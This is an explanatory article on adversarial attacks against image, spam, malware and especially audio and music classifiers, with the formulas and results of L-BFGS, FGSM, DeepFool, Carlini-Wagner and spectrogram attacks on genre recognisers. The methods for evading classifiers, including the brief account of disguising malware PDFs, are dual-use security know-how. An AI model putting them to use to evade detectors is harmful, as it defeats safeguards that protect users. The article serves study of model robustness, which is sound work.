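# Adversarial attacks on audio and music classifiers

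## How adversarial examples work and how classifiers take in sound

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into labelled classes, gives a wrong answer. The signal added to the original is called the perturbation. Researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks using photographs and handwritten digits. From 2015 they extended this work to programs that name the genre of a song, tell a gunshot from a car horn, or match an upload against a catalogue of copyrighted recordings. In these cases the perturbation is a much quieter signal mixed into the recording. A listener should still hear the same flute or song, while the classifier outputs a different label.

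How much such an attack matters in practice depends largely on whether people can hear the perturbation and whether it transfers, meaning that an adversarial example built on one model also fools another. Transfer matters because an outsider attacking a commercial system usually cannot see inside it. Both questions had already come up in the 2013 work on images.

### The discovery in image classifiers

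In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a different answer. They tested small networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST (a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel images), AlexNet (a leading photograph classifier of the time) and a network of about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. For every image they tried, on every network, they found a near-identical image that the network got wrong. On AlexNet, the average perturbation size over 64 photographs was 0.0065 per pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. AlexNet gave the label "ostrich" to every altered photograph printed in the paper.

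The direction of a perturbation evidently matters much more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise of size 1.0 to images of digits, people could hardly read them, yet the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations of about 0.06, found by deliberate search, reduced accuracy to zero.

To test transfer, the same team split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained separate networks on each half. They built adversarial examples on one network and fed them to the others. The table gives the error rates for examples built on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

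| Change made to the test digits | Network with other layer sizes, same training half | Network with the same layer sizes, other training half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful perturbation (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbation amplified to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

These networks misread about 2% of clean digits, so an error rate of 5.9% shows a real but weak effect, which becomes strong when the perturbation is amplified. The perturbations that are hardest to notice are also the most closely fitted to a single model, so an attacker who wants to fool other models has to make them larger and easier to notice. The networks here were tiny and went out of use long ago, but the same tradeoff appears in attacks on sound.

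The name "adversarial example" dates from this work, but the idea of fooling a trained classifier is older. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls it a misconception that the field began in 2014. It dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues defeated linear spam filters. *Adversarial Classification*, a seminar abstract by Domingos (2004), describes the general problem that most data-mining methods assume the data arise independently of the person analysing them, while spammers and fraudsters change their data to produce false negatives. Lowd and Meek later developed further attacks on spam filters, according to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020).

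*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, is the closest forerunner of the later methods. It describes an attack that disguised PDF files carrying malware. The detectors counted keywords in each file, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them risked breaking the file. The attack followed the slope of the detector's score downhill to choose what to add, and got past a linear detector almost every time with 5 to 10 additions. It worked nearly as well when attackers had only their own copy of the detector, trained on 100 files that the real one had labelled. The altered PDF did not have to look like the original, as long as the malware still ran.

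### What the attacker wants and knows

Write $x$ for the original input, $r$ for the perturbation and $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier assigns. Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as a minimisation:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=k \quad\text{and}\quad x+r \text{ a valid input.}$$

Here $k$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, which makes this a targeted attack. "Valid" means that pixels stay between 0 and 1, or audio samples between −1 and 1. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the condition becomes $f(x+r)\neq f(x)$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the untargeted attack as weaker, since anyone who can run a targeted attack can try every wrong label and keep the successful example closest to the original.

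The double bars stand for a measure of size, and there are several to choose from. The Lp norms form a family:

$$\lVert r\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_i |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$ this is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the perturbation's total energy. As $p$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the largest absolute value in the perturbation, the L-infinity norm. By convention, L0 counts how many values changed. An attack that minimises L0 makes a few large changes, while one that limits L-infinity may change every sample by a tiny amount.

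Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how the output responds to each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, or nothing. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) uses three levels for audio: perfect knowledge, limited knowledge (the architecture and the outputs) and zero knowledge. An attacker without the weights of the target, or victim, model can build the adversarial example on a substitute model and then try it on the victim. Biggio and colleagues' home-made detector was such a substitute. The attack on the substitute is a white-box attack, so the methods below apply to both kinds of attack.

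### Four ways to find the perturbation

The minimisation above is hard to solve directly because a label jumps from one class to the next, leaving no slope for an optimiser to follow. All four methods instead use a smooth quantity, either the training loss or the numerical score that the network computes for each class.

**L-BFGS.** Szegedy and colleagues replaced the hard condition with a penalty:

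$$\min_r\; c\,\lVert r\rVert + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,k) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The loss falls as the network gives class $k$ a higher probability. The constant $c$ controls how strongly the method penalises larger perturbations. The method is named after the optimiser that solves the problem for a given value of $c$, a standard routine that estimates curvature from successive gradients. An outer search then adjusts $c$ to find the smallest perturbation that still produces label $k$. The result is approximate because a neural network's loss has many local minima. The method is also slow because it repeats the optimisation for each value of $c$.

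**The fast gradient sign method.** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up on finding the smallest perturbation and took one step:

$$r=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

$J$ is the cost that training minimises, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. The gradient's sign at each input value shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the cost. The method moves every value by the same amount $\epsilon$ in that direction, ignoring the gradient's magnitude. This needs only one backward pass through the network. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the cost for label $k$ and changes the input to lower it. A later refinement by Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping the total change to each value within $\epsilon$. Carlini and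 Wagner report that this works better than one large step.

**DeepFool.** This untargeted method comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. It starts from a case with an exact answer. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a linear score $s(x)=w^\top x+b$. The boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and the shortest way there is straight across, along $w$:

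$$r=-\frac{s(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w.$$

If $w=(3,4)$ and the score is 5, then $\lVert w\rVert_2^2=25$ and $r=(-0.6,-0.8)$, a step of length 1 that lowers the score from 5 to 0. With more than two classes, there is one such boundary for each rival class, and the attack moves toward the nearest. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then scales up the whole perturbation by 2% so that the input crosses the boundary instead of landing on it. Because each step uses only the boundary nearest to the current point, the final perturbation is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

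**Carlini–Wagner.** Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty form but changed what the penalty measures. Let $s_i(x)$ be the network's raw score for class $i$, before the final layer turns scores into probabilities. Their L2 attack solves

$$\min_r\; \lVert r\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+r),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq k}s_i(x')-s_k(x'),\;-\kappa\Big).$$

The function $g$ is the margin by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of the target class $k$. With $\kappa=0$, it falls to zero as soon as class $k$ takes the lead. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the optimiser then only reduces the distance. A positive $\kappa$ requires class $k$ to lead by at least that amount, so the perturbation is larger and the classifier makes the mistake with more confidence. The attack expresses each pixel through a tanh function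 that stays within the permitted range, which keeps the input valid without clipping. A binary search finds the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. They attribute the trouble with probability-based penalties to how much their gradients vary. The average gradient of one such penalty was about $2^{-20}$ around a correctly classified image and about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to get the search moving therefore makes it overshoot near the end. Differences between raw scores change at a steadier rate.

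Their attacks also defeated defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new ones succeeded on every image. Biggio and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade than linear detectors because the slope of their score was almost zero over large regions, where the search stalled. The search got past these regions once the attack also pulled the file towards typical harmless ones. A low success rate, in audio experiments as elsewhere, can therefore reflect a weak attack as easily as a strong model.

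### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that test sets almost never contain one, but lie in pockets scattered so densely through the input space that there is one near every input. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, which can be illustrated with a linear model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. If every value shifts by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each shift raises the score. With $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

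A second of audio at a common sampling rate has 16,000 samples. If each shifts by 0.001 against weights of average size 0.01, the score moves by

$$16{,}000\times 0.001\times 0.01=0.16.$$

Ten seconds of audio have 160,000 samples, so the same shift moves the score by 1.6, although no sample changes by more than 0.001. Random noise of that size, with each sign picked by coin toss, mostly cancels out. Its typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of samples. If all weights have size 0.01, that effect is about 0.0013 for the short clip and 0.004 for the long one. Over ten seconds, the aligned perturbation therefore moves the score about 400 times as far as noise of equal strength.

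The same arithmetic connects the fast gradient sign method to DeepFool. If we measure distance by the largest change to any coordinate instead of Euclidean length, the shortest path to a linear boundary changes every coordinate by $|s(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_1$, in the direction that moves the score towards zero. Here $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For the one-second clip that sum is 160, so bringing a score of 0.16 to zero takes a shift of 0.001 per sample, as before.

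Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers deliberately keep them nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. Their main evidence is that the crude one-step attack works. On MNIST with $\epsilon=0.25$, which leaves the digits readable to people, a simple linear-type classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deeper design of the period, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. On photographs, shifting each value by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network from 2014. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's score rises almost linearly along the straight line from an original to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

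The linear account also explains transfer better than the pockets do. If adversarial examples depend on a broad direction, two models that learn similar weights from similar data will share that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by giving one network's adversarial examples to two simpler models. When both the original network and the simpler model erred, a linear-type classifier picked the same wrong digit as the network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear, matched it 54.3% of the time. This is good evidence for a shared linear component, though they say it does not explain every mistake.

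Retraining a network on its own adversarial examples weakened the effect without removing it. The maxout network's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and examples built on the original network still caused a 19.6% error rate in the retrained one. Researchers are still studying why the weakness is so common. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* is a 2026 theoretical paper on convolutional networks, which much audio work also uses.

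For sound, the growth with length applies only to the stretch of audio the model takes in at once. Many systems cut a recording into short pieces and average the outputs, so the attacker has to find a separate perturbation for each piece of a ten-second file.

### What an audio classifier receives

Image classifiers usually take in pixels directly, whereas audio classifiers take in sound in one of three forms. The form determines what an attacker can change.

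The simplest input is the raw waveform, the list of air-pressure samples stored in an uncompressed file. At a sampling rate of 32 kHz, a network receives 32,000 numbers for each second of sound. Any perturbation of these numbers is itself a playable sound, as long as the perturbed samples stay within the valid range.

Most systems first turn the waveform into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short stretch of time. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, describe a typical recipe for music. Software cuts the waveform into overlapping windows of $L=1024$ samples, each starting $H=512$ samples after the last, and fades the edges of every window with a smooth curve $w$. For window $u$ and frequency band $m$ it then computes

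$$F[m,u]=\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} w[l]\;x[l+uH]\;e^{-2\pi i m l/L}.$$

Each result is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the frequency, and its angle, called the phase, gives the wave's position in its cycle. The magnitude spectrogram keeps the magnitude and discards the phase. At 22,050 samples per second, a window lasts 46 milliseconds and yields 513 magnitudes. The convolutional networks of Kereliuk and colleagues took in 100 windows at a time, as a 513 by 100 table covering about 2.35 seconds.

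An attacker can compute a perturbation for that table just as for a picture, but the perturbed table may be one that no real sound produces, because neighbouring windows share half their samples and their columns therefore cannot vary independently.

The third form, the log-mel spectrogram, also groups the frequencies into bands roughly as the ear does, narrow at low pitch and wide at high pitch, and puts the energy in each band on a logarithmic scale. Four of the five networks that Subramanian and colleagues attacked used this form, and the fifth took the raw waveform. Three of the four used audio with 32,000 samples per second, windows of 1,024 samples with a step of 512, and 64 bands. These settings reduce 32,000 numbers per second to about 4,000.

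Both steps affect an attack. Grouping merges fine differences between high frequencies. In a companion paper, *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019) suspected that this leads a network to rely less on the highest frequencies, after the waveform and log-mel versions of one network reacted differently to the loss of high frequencies. The logarithm enlarges small changes in quiet passages. Raising the energy of a band from a hundred-millionth to a millionth moves the log-mel value as much as raising it from a hundredth to one, though the second change is a million times larger in energy. An attacker can therefore alter such an input substantially with very small changes in energy where the sound is nearly silent, at least where the software sets no minimum energy.

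A white-box attack can still target the sound itself. Windowing, frequency analysis, grouping and the logarithm all have usable derivatives, so an attacker can backpropagate from the network's output through the spectrogram to the individual audio samples.

### Measuring the perturbation in decibels

Audio papers usually state the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the L2 norm of the original with that of the perturbation:

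$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert r\rVert_2}\ \text{dB}.$$

A higher number means a smaller perturbation. At 20 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the original's amplitude, at 40 dB a hundredth, and at 50 dB about 1/316. The corresponding energy ratios are 1 to 100, 1 to 10,000 and 1 to 100,000.

The image results can be converted to the same scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average ratio $\lVert r\rVert_2/\lVert x\rVert_2$ for three of the four methods, and the decibel figures below are converted from those averages. For the fast gradient sign method, they used the smallest $\epsilon$ that fooled the network on 90% of images.

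| Network and images | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0.20 (14 dB) | 0.25 (12 dB) | 1.0 (0 dB) |
| Network in Network, small photographs | 0.023 (33 dB) | 0.024 (32 dB) | 0.12 (18 dB) |
| GoogLeNet, large photographs | 0.0019 (54 dB) | not reported | 0.047 (27 dB) |

On large photographs, changing only the attack method can change the SNR by 27 dB, so an SNR figure depends on the attack as much as on the model. DeepFool and L-BFGS find perturbations of almost the same size, but on the small photographs DeepFool needed about 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS more than 50. The ratio of perturbation size to image size also falls steeply between the digits, which have 784 input values each, and the large photographs, which have about 150,000. This fits the linear account, although the image sets differ in other ways too. Ten seconds of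 audio at 16,000 samples per second has about as many values as one large photograph.

SNR measures the size of a perturbation relative to the recording, not how audible it is. Suppose a ten-second recording has an average amplitude of 0.1 and the perturbation's SNR is 40 dB. If the perturbation is spread evenly, its amplitude is 0.001, a faint hiss that loud music may cover completely. If the same energy is concentrated in a tenth of a second, its amplitude is 0.01, and listeners will hear a distinct burst if it falls in a pause. The SNR is 40 dB in both cases. Audibility also depends on frequency, because the ear is more sensitive to some pitches than to others and a loud tone can mask a quieter one close to it in pitch. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance measure perfectly matches human perception of images. An audio paper that reports a high SNR therefore still needs a listening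 test or a model of hearing to establish whether people can hear the perturbation.

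## Music genre recognisers in 2015: the image attack rebuilt for spectrograms

By 2015 several teams had reported that deep neural networks could identify a recording's genre with about 80% accuracy. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen doubted that these networks had learned much about music. They adapted Szegedy and colleagues' image attack to audio to see how small a change to a recording would alter the network's answer. Their conference paper, *Deep Learning, Audio Adversaries, and Music Content Analysis* (2015), showed that the attack could make one kind of network behave in any way they chose. A longer journal article the same year added convolutional networks, a second music dataset and an attempted defence.

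### The networks and the music

GTZAN, the public dataset that genre researchers use most, has 100 excerpts of 30 seconds in each of ten genres. The Latin Music Database, a private collection, has 3,229 full tracks spread unevenly over ten genres, and the team used the first 30 seconds of each. They split each collection into training and test sets twice, once at random and once by artist. The split by artist kept all of an artist's recordings in the same set, so that a network could not classify test tracks by recognising a singer from its training data. For GTZAN, this second split also left out 70 faulty files, including duplicates and distorted recordings.

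The plain network takes in one 46-millisecond window at a time and passes its 513 magnitudes through three layers of 50 or 500 units. A 30-second excerpt contains about 1,290 windows, and the system averages the network's probabilities across them to choose a genre. The convolutional network takes in 100 windows at once. Its first filters span 400 frequency bands but only 4 windows, because the overtones of a single note stretch far up the spectrum. For GTZAN, the team added a random forest of 500 decision trees. The trees vote on the genre using the values in the plain network's hidden layers, summarised over five seconds, and this vote replaces the network's own choice.

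All the networks take plain magnitudes as input, with no mel grouping or logarithm. Before the first layer, the software subtracts each frequency band's average over the training set and divides by the band's standard deviation.

### Keeping the altered spectrogram playable

Most altered magnitude tables match no real sound, because the windows overlap. Each window of 1,024 samples yields 1,024 numbers, counting both magnitudes and phases, but adds only 512 new samples, so the full table holds twice as many numbers as the sound has samples. Kereliuk and colleagues therefore repaired the table after every step of the attack.

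Let $X$ be the magnitude table of the original recording, $X^{(i)}$ the table after $i$ rounds, and $k$ the genre that the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to genre $k$. Each round starts with a small step that lowers the loss:

$$V = X^{(i)} - \mu\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\big(X^{(i)},k\big),\qquad \mu=0.1.$$

The article has a plus sign here, in both the formula and the pseudo-code. With a plus sign, the step would raise the loss and make genre $k$ less likely, so the attack's reported success suggests that the error is in the article and not in the software. The same plus sign appears in the training procedure, where it would make the networks steadily worse.

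The next operation turns $V$ into a table that belongs to a real sound. It sets negative entries to zero, since a magnitude cannot be negative, and gives each entry the phase that the original recording had at that point. An inverse Fourier transform then produces a waveform. Applying the forward transform to this waveform and keeping only the magnitudes gives a new table $W$, which is valid because it comes from an actual waveform. This is one pass of a method that Griffin and Lim published in 1984. The full method repeats the pass many times to bring the valid table as close as possible to the desired one, but Kereliuk and colleagues found one pass sufficient. Each pass undoes part of the gradient step before it, and the next round takes another step.

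The third operation enforces the limit on size. If $W$ has moved too far from the original, the algorithm pulls it back along a straight line:

$$X^{(i+1)}=\frac{W+\nu X}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\lVert W-X\rVert_2}{\lVert X\rVert_2\,10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}}-1\right).$$

Suppose the original table has norm 100 and the limit is 15 dB, so the perturbation can have norm at most 17.8. If the repaired table lies 35.6 away from the original, $\nu$ equals 1 and the new table is the midpoint between $W$ and $X$, exactly at the limit. If the repaired table is already within the limit, $\nu$ is 0 and the table doesn't change. The midpoint of two valid tables is not always exactly valid, though the error should be small when the two sounds have nearly the same phases. The limit applies to the magnitude table and not directly to the waveform.

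The rounds stop when the network's average probability for genre $k$ reaches a chosen confidence, usually 0.9, or after 100 rounds. If the attack reaches the 100-round limit first, it may have failed, in which case the song keeps its old label or gets one other than $k$. Later attacks, such as the one in *End-to-end adversarial white box attacks on music instrument classification* (2020), change the waveform directly and need no repair.

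### What the attack achieved

In the first set of tests, the attacker picked one of the ten genres at random for each song and tried to make the network choose it. The random genre is correct one time in ten, so a fully successful attack lowers accuracy to about 0.10, not zero. In the second set, the attacker always tried to force a wrong answer, with no practical limit on the size of the perturbation. For every network in the table, the training and test sets had no artists in common, and "accuracy" is the average over genres.

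| System and music | What the attacker demanded | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with random forest, GTZAN | random genre, confidence 0.9, at least 15 dB | 0.49 | chance | 23.0 dB |
| Convolutional network, Latin music | random genre, confidence 0.9, at least 15 dB | 0.63 | 0.41 | 15.8 dB |
| Convolutional network, Latin music | random genre, confidence 0.5, no limit | 0.63 | 0.28 | 11.2 dB |
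| Plain network, Latin music | any wrong genre, confidence 0.5, no limit | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
| Convolutional network, Latin music | any wrong genre, confidence 0.5, no limit | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |

At 37.8 dB, a perturbation with about 1.3% of the music's amplitude reduced the plain network's accuracy to 3%. In the GTZAN test, the attack targeted only the network beneath the random forest, but the forest made errors too. This is the closest these experiments come to showing transfer, though it is not very close, because the forest gets all its input from the attacked network. It does show that putting an undisclosed classifier on top of a known network gives little protection.

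The convolutional network resisted the attack better. With the 15 dB limit, the mean SNR was 15.8 dB, so the limit probably stopped the attack on many songs. Removing the limit lowered accuracy further but made the music sound much worse. An SNR of 9.6 dB means the perturbation has a third of the music's amplitude, and at 0.11 dB, the lowest value in these unlimited tests, it is about as strong as the music itself. Kereliuk and colleagues reasonably conclude that convolutional networks are more robust to this attack. But an attacker with no size limit could in principle replace the whole song with one of a different genre, so a perfect search would always succeed. The 21% of answers that stayed correct must therefore be partly due to the limits of the search, which takes a fixed number of small steps and has to survive a repair after each one. Nobody in 2015 had tried the stronger attack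 that Carlini and Wagner published the following year.

The team also took ten recordings, seven with horses in the title for reasons explained below, and tried to make the plain network with the random forest classify each one as each of the ten genres. All but one attempt succeeded. The average SNR was 34.5 dB for a target confidence of 0.5 and 26.8 dB for 0.9, but it varied widely between songs. At the lower confidence, Simian Mobile Disco's "10000 Horses Can't Be Wrong" was classified as pop at 47 dB, while Willie Nelson's "A Horse Called Music" was classified as pop only at 21 dB, with a perturbation twenty times as strong relative to the music.

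Kereliuk and colleagues listened to the altered songs and call the changes "certainly perceptible", unlike the image perturbations they had set out to match. They add that the distortion is very minor and that pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stay the same. This is their own judgement, not the result of a test with independent listeners. Their judgement is plausible, given that DeepFool changed the label of a large photograph at 54 dB. The attack also could not deliberately hide the perturbation under louder sounds, since its only measure of size was total energy.

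Most of the visible change was at high frequencies. In one example, the finale of Mozart's Symphony No. 39 was classified as reggae at 21.1 dB, with the low and middle frequencies almost unchanged. Kereliuk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that faint high-frequency energy strongly affects the networks' decisions. A likely reason is the rescaling of the inputs. Music usually has little energy at the top of the spectrum, so those bands vary little in absolute terms, and dividing by their small standard deviation turns a faint change there into a large one at the first layer. According to the conference paper, simple filtering of the incoming sound did not neutralise the attack.

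### Training on altered songs

Goodfellow and colleagues had greatly reduced an image network's errors on adversarial examples by including such examples in its training. Kereliuk and colleagues tried the same defence on the Latin music. Their own attack was too slow to run throughout training, so they made each training example with a single gradient step towards a randomly drawn genre. They then trained the network to still give the original label.

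The defence barely improved accuracy under attack, which rose from 0.03 to 0.06 for the plain network and stayed at 0.21 for the convolutional one. The perturbations needed were about the same size as before, at 36.5 dB compared with 37.8 dB for the plain network and 9.7 dB compared with 9.6 dB for the convolutional one. Accuracy on unaltered songs fell from 0.63 to 0.55 and 0.56 for the two networks.

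Their explanation is that adversarial examples fill the input space so densely that training on a few gives no protection against the rest. A mismatch between the training and test attacks may be a simpler explanation, which the experiment does not rule out. The networks were trained on examples made with one weak step, then tested against an attack of up to 100 steps. The training examples also skipped the repair, so many were tables that no sound could produce, whereas the attack used only repaired ones. In the image experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained and tested with the same kind of one-step attack. The 2015 result is therefore evidence against this single-step form of adversarial training, but it is weak evidence about the more computationally demanding forms that later audio work tried.

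### Clever Hans and the genre benchmark

The horses in the song titles refer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until controlled experiments showed that he was responding to involuntary movements of the people who questioned him. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, calls a system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem but does not. He argues that researchers usually consider only two explanations for a high score, which are that the system was lucky or that it learned the task. A third is that the system learned some quirk shared by the training and test recordings that has nothing to do with genre.

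All 100 pop excerpts in GTZAN come from four artists, 25 from each. Under a random split, a network that recognises those four artists will do as well on pop as one that recognises the genre. When Kereliuk and colleagues separated the artists between training and test data, the accuracy of their best-documented system fell from 0.81 to 0.49, and the other versions fell by similar amounts. A much simpler classifier then did slightly better, beating all but one of the sixteen versions built on deep networks. It used 13 standard measures of the spectrum's shape and a count of how often the waveform crosses zero.

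This casts doubt on earlier claims that deep networks had learned better features than engineers had designed by hand. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, in *Are deep neural networks really learning relevant features?*, trace two such claims to GTZAN. The dataset's faults also affect some systems more than others. Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, tested several kinds of genre recogniser with and without the faults and concluded that one could not tell from the scores in 100 published studies which system was better.

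The fall from 0.81 to 0.49 is strong evidence that much of the original score came from something other than genre, but the artists may not be the only cause, because the second split also removed duplicates and left 443 excerpts for training instead of 500. The fall also doesn't show that the remaining accuracy has nothing to do with genre, since guessing among ten genres would score only 0.10. On the Latin music, the deep networks did much better than the simple classifier even with the artists separated. Sturm would reply that nobody knows what the remaining accuracy depends on until someone tests for it.

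Sturm ran such a test on a network that sorted ballroom music into seven dances. It labelled 190 of 206 test recordings correctly, and its inputs described how the sound repeats over time, which could have let it recognise the rhythms of the cha-cha or the waltz. Sturm changed one property of the recordings at a time. Shifting the pitch by up to 16% made little difference. Changing the tempo by at most 6%, with the pitch unchanged, could raise accuracy to 100% or reduce it to the level of guessing, depending on which way he adjusted each recording. By choosing the tempo, he could make the network label every cha-cha in the test set as a rumba, a tango, a samba or a waltz.

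Two further tests supported the same conclusion. Sturm fed the network only bursts of noise at a steady rate, and it confidently assigned particular dances to particular rates. Stressing every second, third or fourth burst made little difference, so a stress on every third beat did not make the network choose waltz. He then generated 6,020 random drum patterns at a tempo typical of jive. The network labelled 447 of them with maximum confidence, but only 128 of these as jive, and 122 as waltz. He concluded that the network relied on tempo or something close to it, because each dance in that dataset had its own typical tempo.

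Tempo is arguably a legitimate cue, since competition rules prescribe a tempo for each dance. Sturm counters that the dataset's makers intended it for learning rhythmic patterns, that several of its recordings break the competition rules, and that the network is useless to anyone who wants to find music by its rhythm. Still, a system that identifies dances by tempo has learned something true about dances, unlike a system that identifies pop by four singers.

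### Whether adversarial examples add to the case

Kereliuk and colleagues present their attack as further evidence that the network does not rely on a song's notes, words or instruments, since the altered song keeps all three, yet the network gives it a different genre with high confidence. They liken the attack to Sturm's earlier experiments, in which he applied mild, randomly chosen filters to recordings until a system's accuracy became perfect or no better than guessing. The 2020 paper on instrument classifiers describes Sturm's method as an untargeted black-box attack, since it needs no knowledge of the model.

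This inference is weaker than it looks, because Goodfellow and colleagues argued that any nearly linear model with thousands of inputs is open to such attacks, as many tiny changes add up. This holds whether the model's weights pick out useful properties or accidental ones. Suppose a network recognised reggae entirely from the rhythm of the bass and guitar, by adding up thousands of magnitudes. An attacker could still change its answer by shifting each magnitude slightly in the right direction, and its mistakes would resemble those of a network that had merely memorised the artists. We cannot distinguish these two kinds of network from the figures above, which all come from networks with artist-separated data. A comparison with networks trained on the random split, which are the most likely to rely on artists, would have directly tested the link between that reliance and vulnerability to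 attack.

Sturm's tempo experiment avoids this difficulty because he named the suspected cue in advance, varied it alone, used pitch as a comparison and then predicted how the network would label new recordings. A gradient search does none of this. It searches hundreds of thousands of magnitudes for the most damaging combination, and the result shows how fragile the network is in the worst case. The position of the perturbation may hint at what the network relies on, as with the high frequencies, but confirming this still requires a controlled test.

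The attack does support Sturm on a narrower point, that a perfect score need not come from any knowledge of genre. The conference experiments made the same system always answer correctly, always answer incorrectly, or always answer "jazz", without changing the music.

### Single frequencies in current networks

The plain and convolutional networks of 2015 went out of use long ago. Developers now usually build a genre classifier by taking a large network already trained on a great deal of speech or other sound and fine-tuning it on a smaller dataset, often still GTZAN. In *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (January 2026), Kelly and Chockler examined eight such networks, five for musical genre and three for the emotion in sung phrases.

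The FreqReX tool needs only the network's outputs. It applies one Fourier transform to the whole recording, which gives about 240,000 frequencies for a 30-second excerpt. It then removes groups of frequencies over many trials and checks whether the label changes, to estimate how much each frequency contributes. Finally, it rebuilds the sound from nothing, adding the most important frequencies first, until the network returns the original label with at least half its original confidence. This partial recording is called a "sufficient" signal. Finding the smallest one would take too long, so FreqReX approximates it.

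Kelly and Chockler attack a network by changing the amplitude of the most important frequency. If the label does not change, they add the next one, up to 1,000 frequencies or 0.4% of the total. Once the label changes, they look for a smaller alteration of the same frequencies that still changes the label. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Network | Labels changed with up to 1,000 frequencies | Of those, changed with one frequency | One frequency, share of all correctly labelled clips |
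|---|---|---|---|
| *Genre* | | | |
| DistilHuBERT, first version | 79% | 58% | 46% |
| DistilHuBERT, second version | 78% | 48% | 37% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| Whisper | 82% | 25% | 21% |
| AST | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| *Emotion* | | | |
| Wav2Vec2 | 99% | 79% | 78% |
| DistilHuBERT | 75% | 35% | 26% |
| Whisper | 99% | 9% | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives a 58% chance that changing one frequency changes the label. That figure matches only the most vulnerable genre network, and it appears to be a percentage of successful attacks rather than of all attempts. The text describes the corresponding figure for emotion this way, and one genre network's figure for five frequencies, 69%, would otherwise be impossible because it exceeds that network's overall success rate of 55%. As a percentage of all correctly labelled clips, the one-frequency rate for genre ranges from 9% to 46%, depending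 on the network. These rates are still remarkable for an attack without access to the weights, and so is the variation between networks.

Changing "one frequency" alters nearly every audio sample, because a single entry in the transform of a whole recording is a steady tone that lasts from beginning to end. The number of altered frequencies is an L0 measure, so it doesn't reflect how loud each change is. Kelly and Chockler say that some changes are practically inaudible, especially in a variant that alters the chosen frequencies only within short stretches of the recording. In one example, a small spike of noise and an imperceptible change in amplitude changed the label from "calm" to "sad". They do not give SNRs comparable with the 2015 figures.

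An ordinary WAV file stores samples as whole numbers, and Kelly and Chockler found that the changes are so small that this rounding often erases them. The attack works reliably only if the attacker can send the network an array of unrounded numbers instead of uploading a sound file, which some programming interfaces allow.

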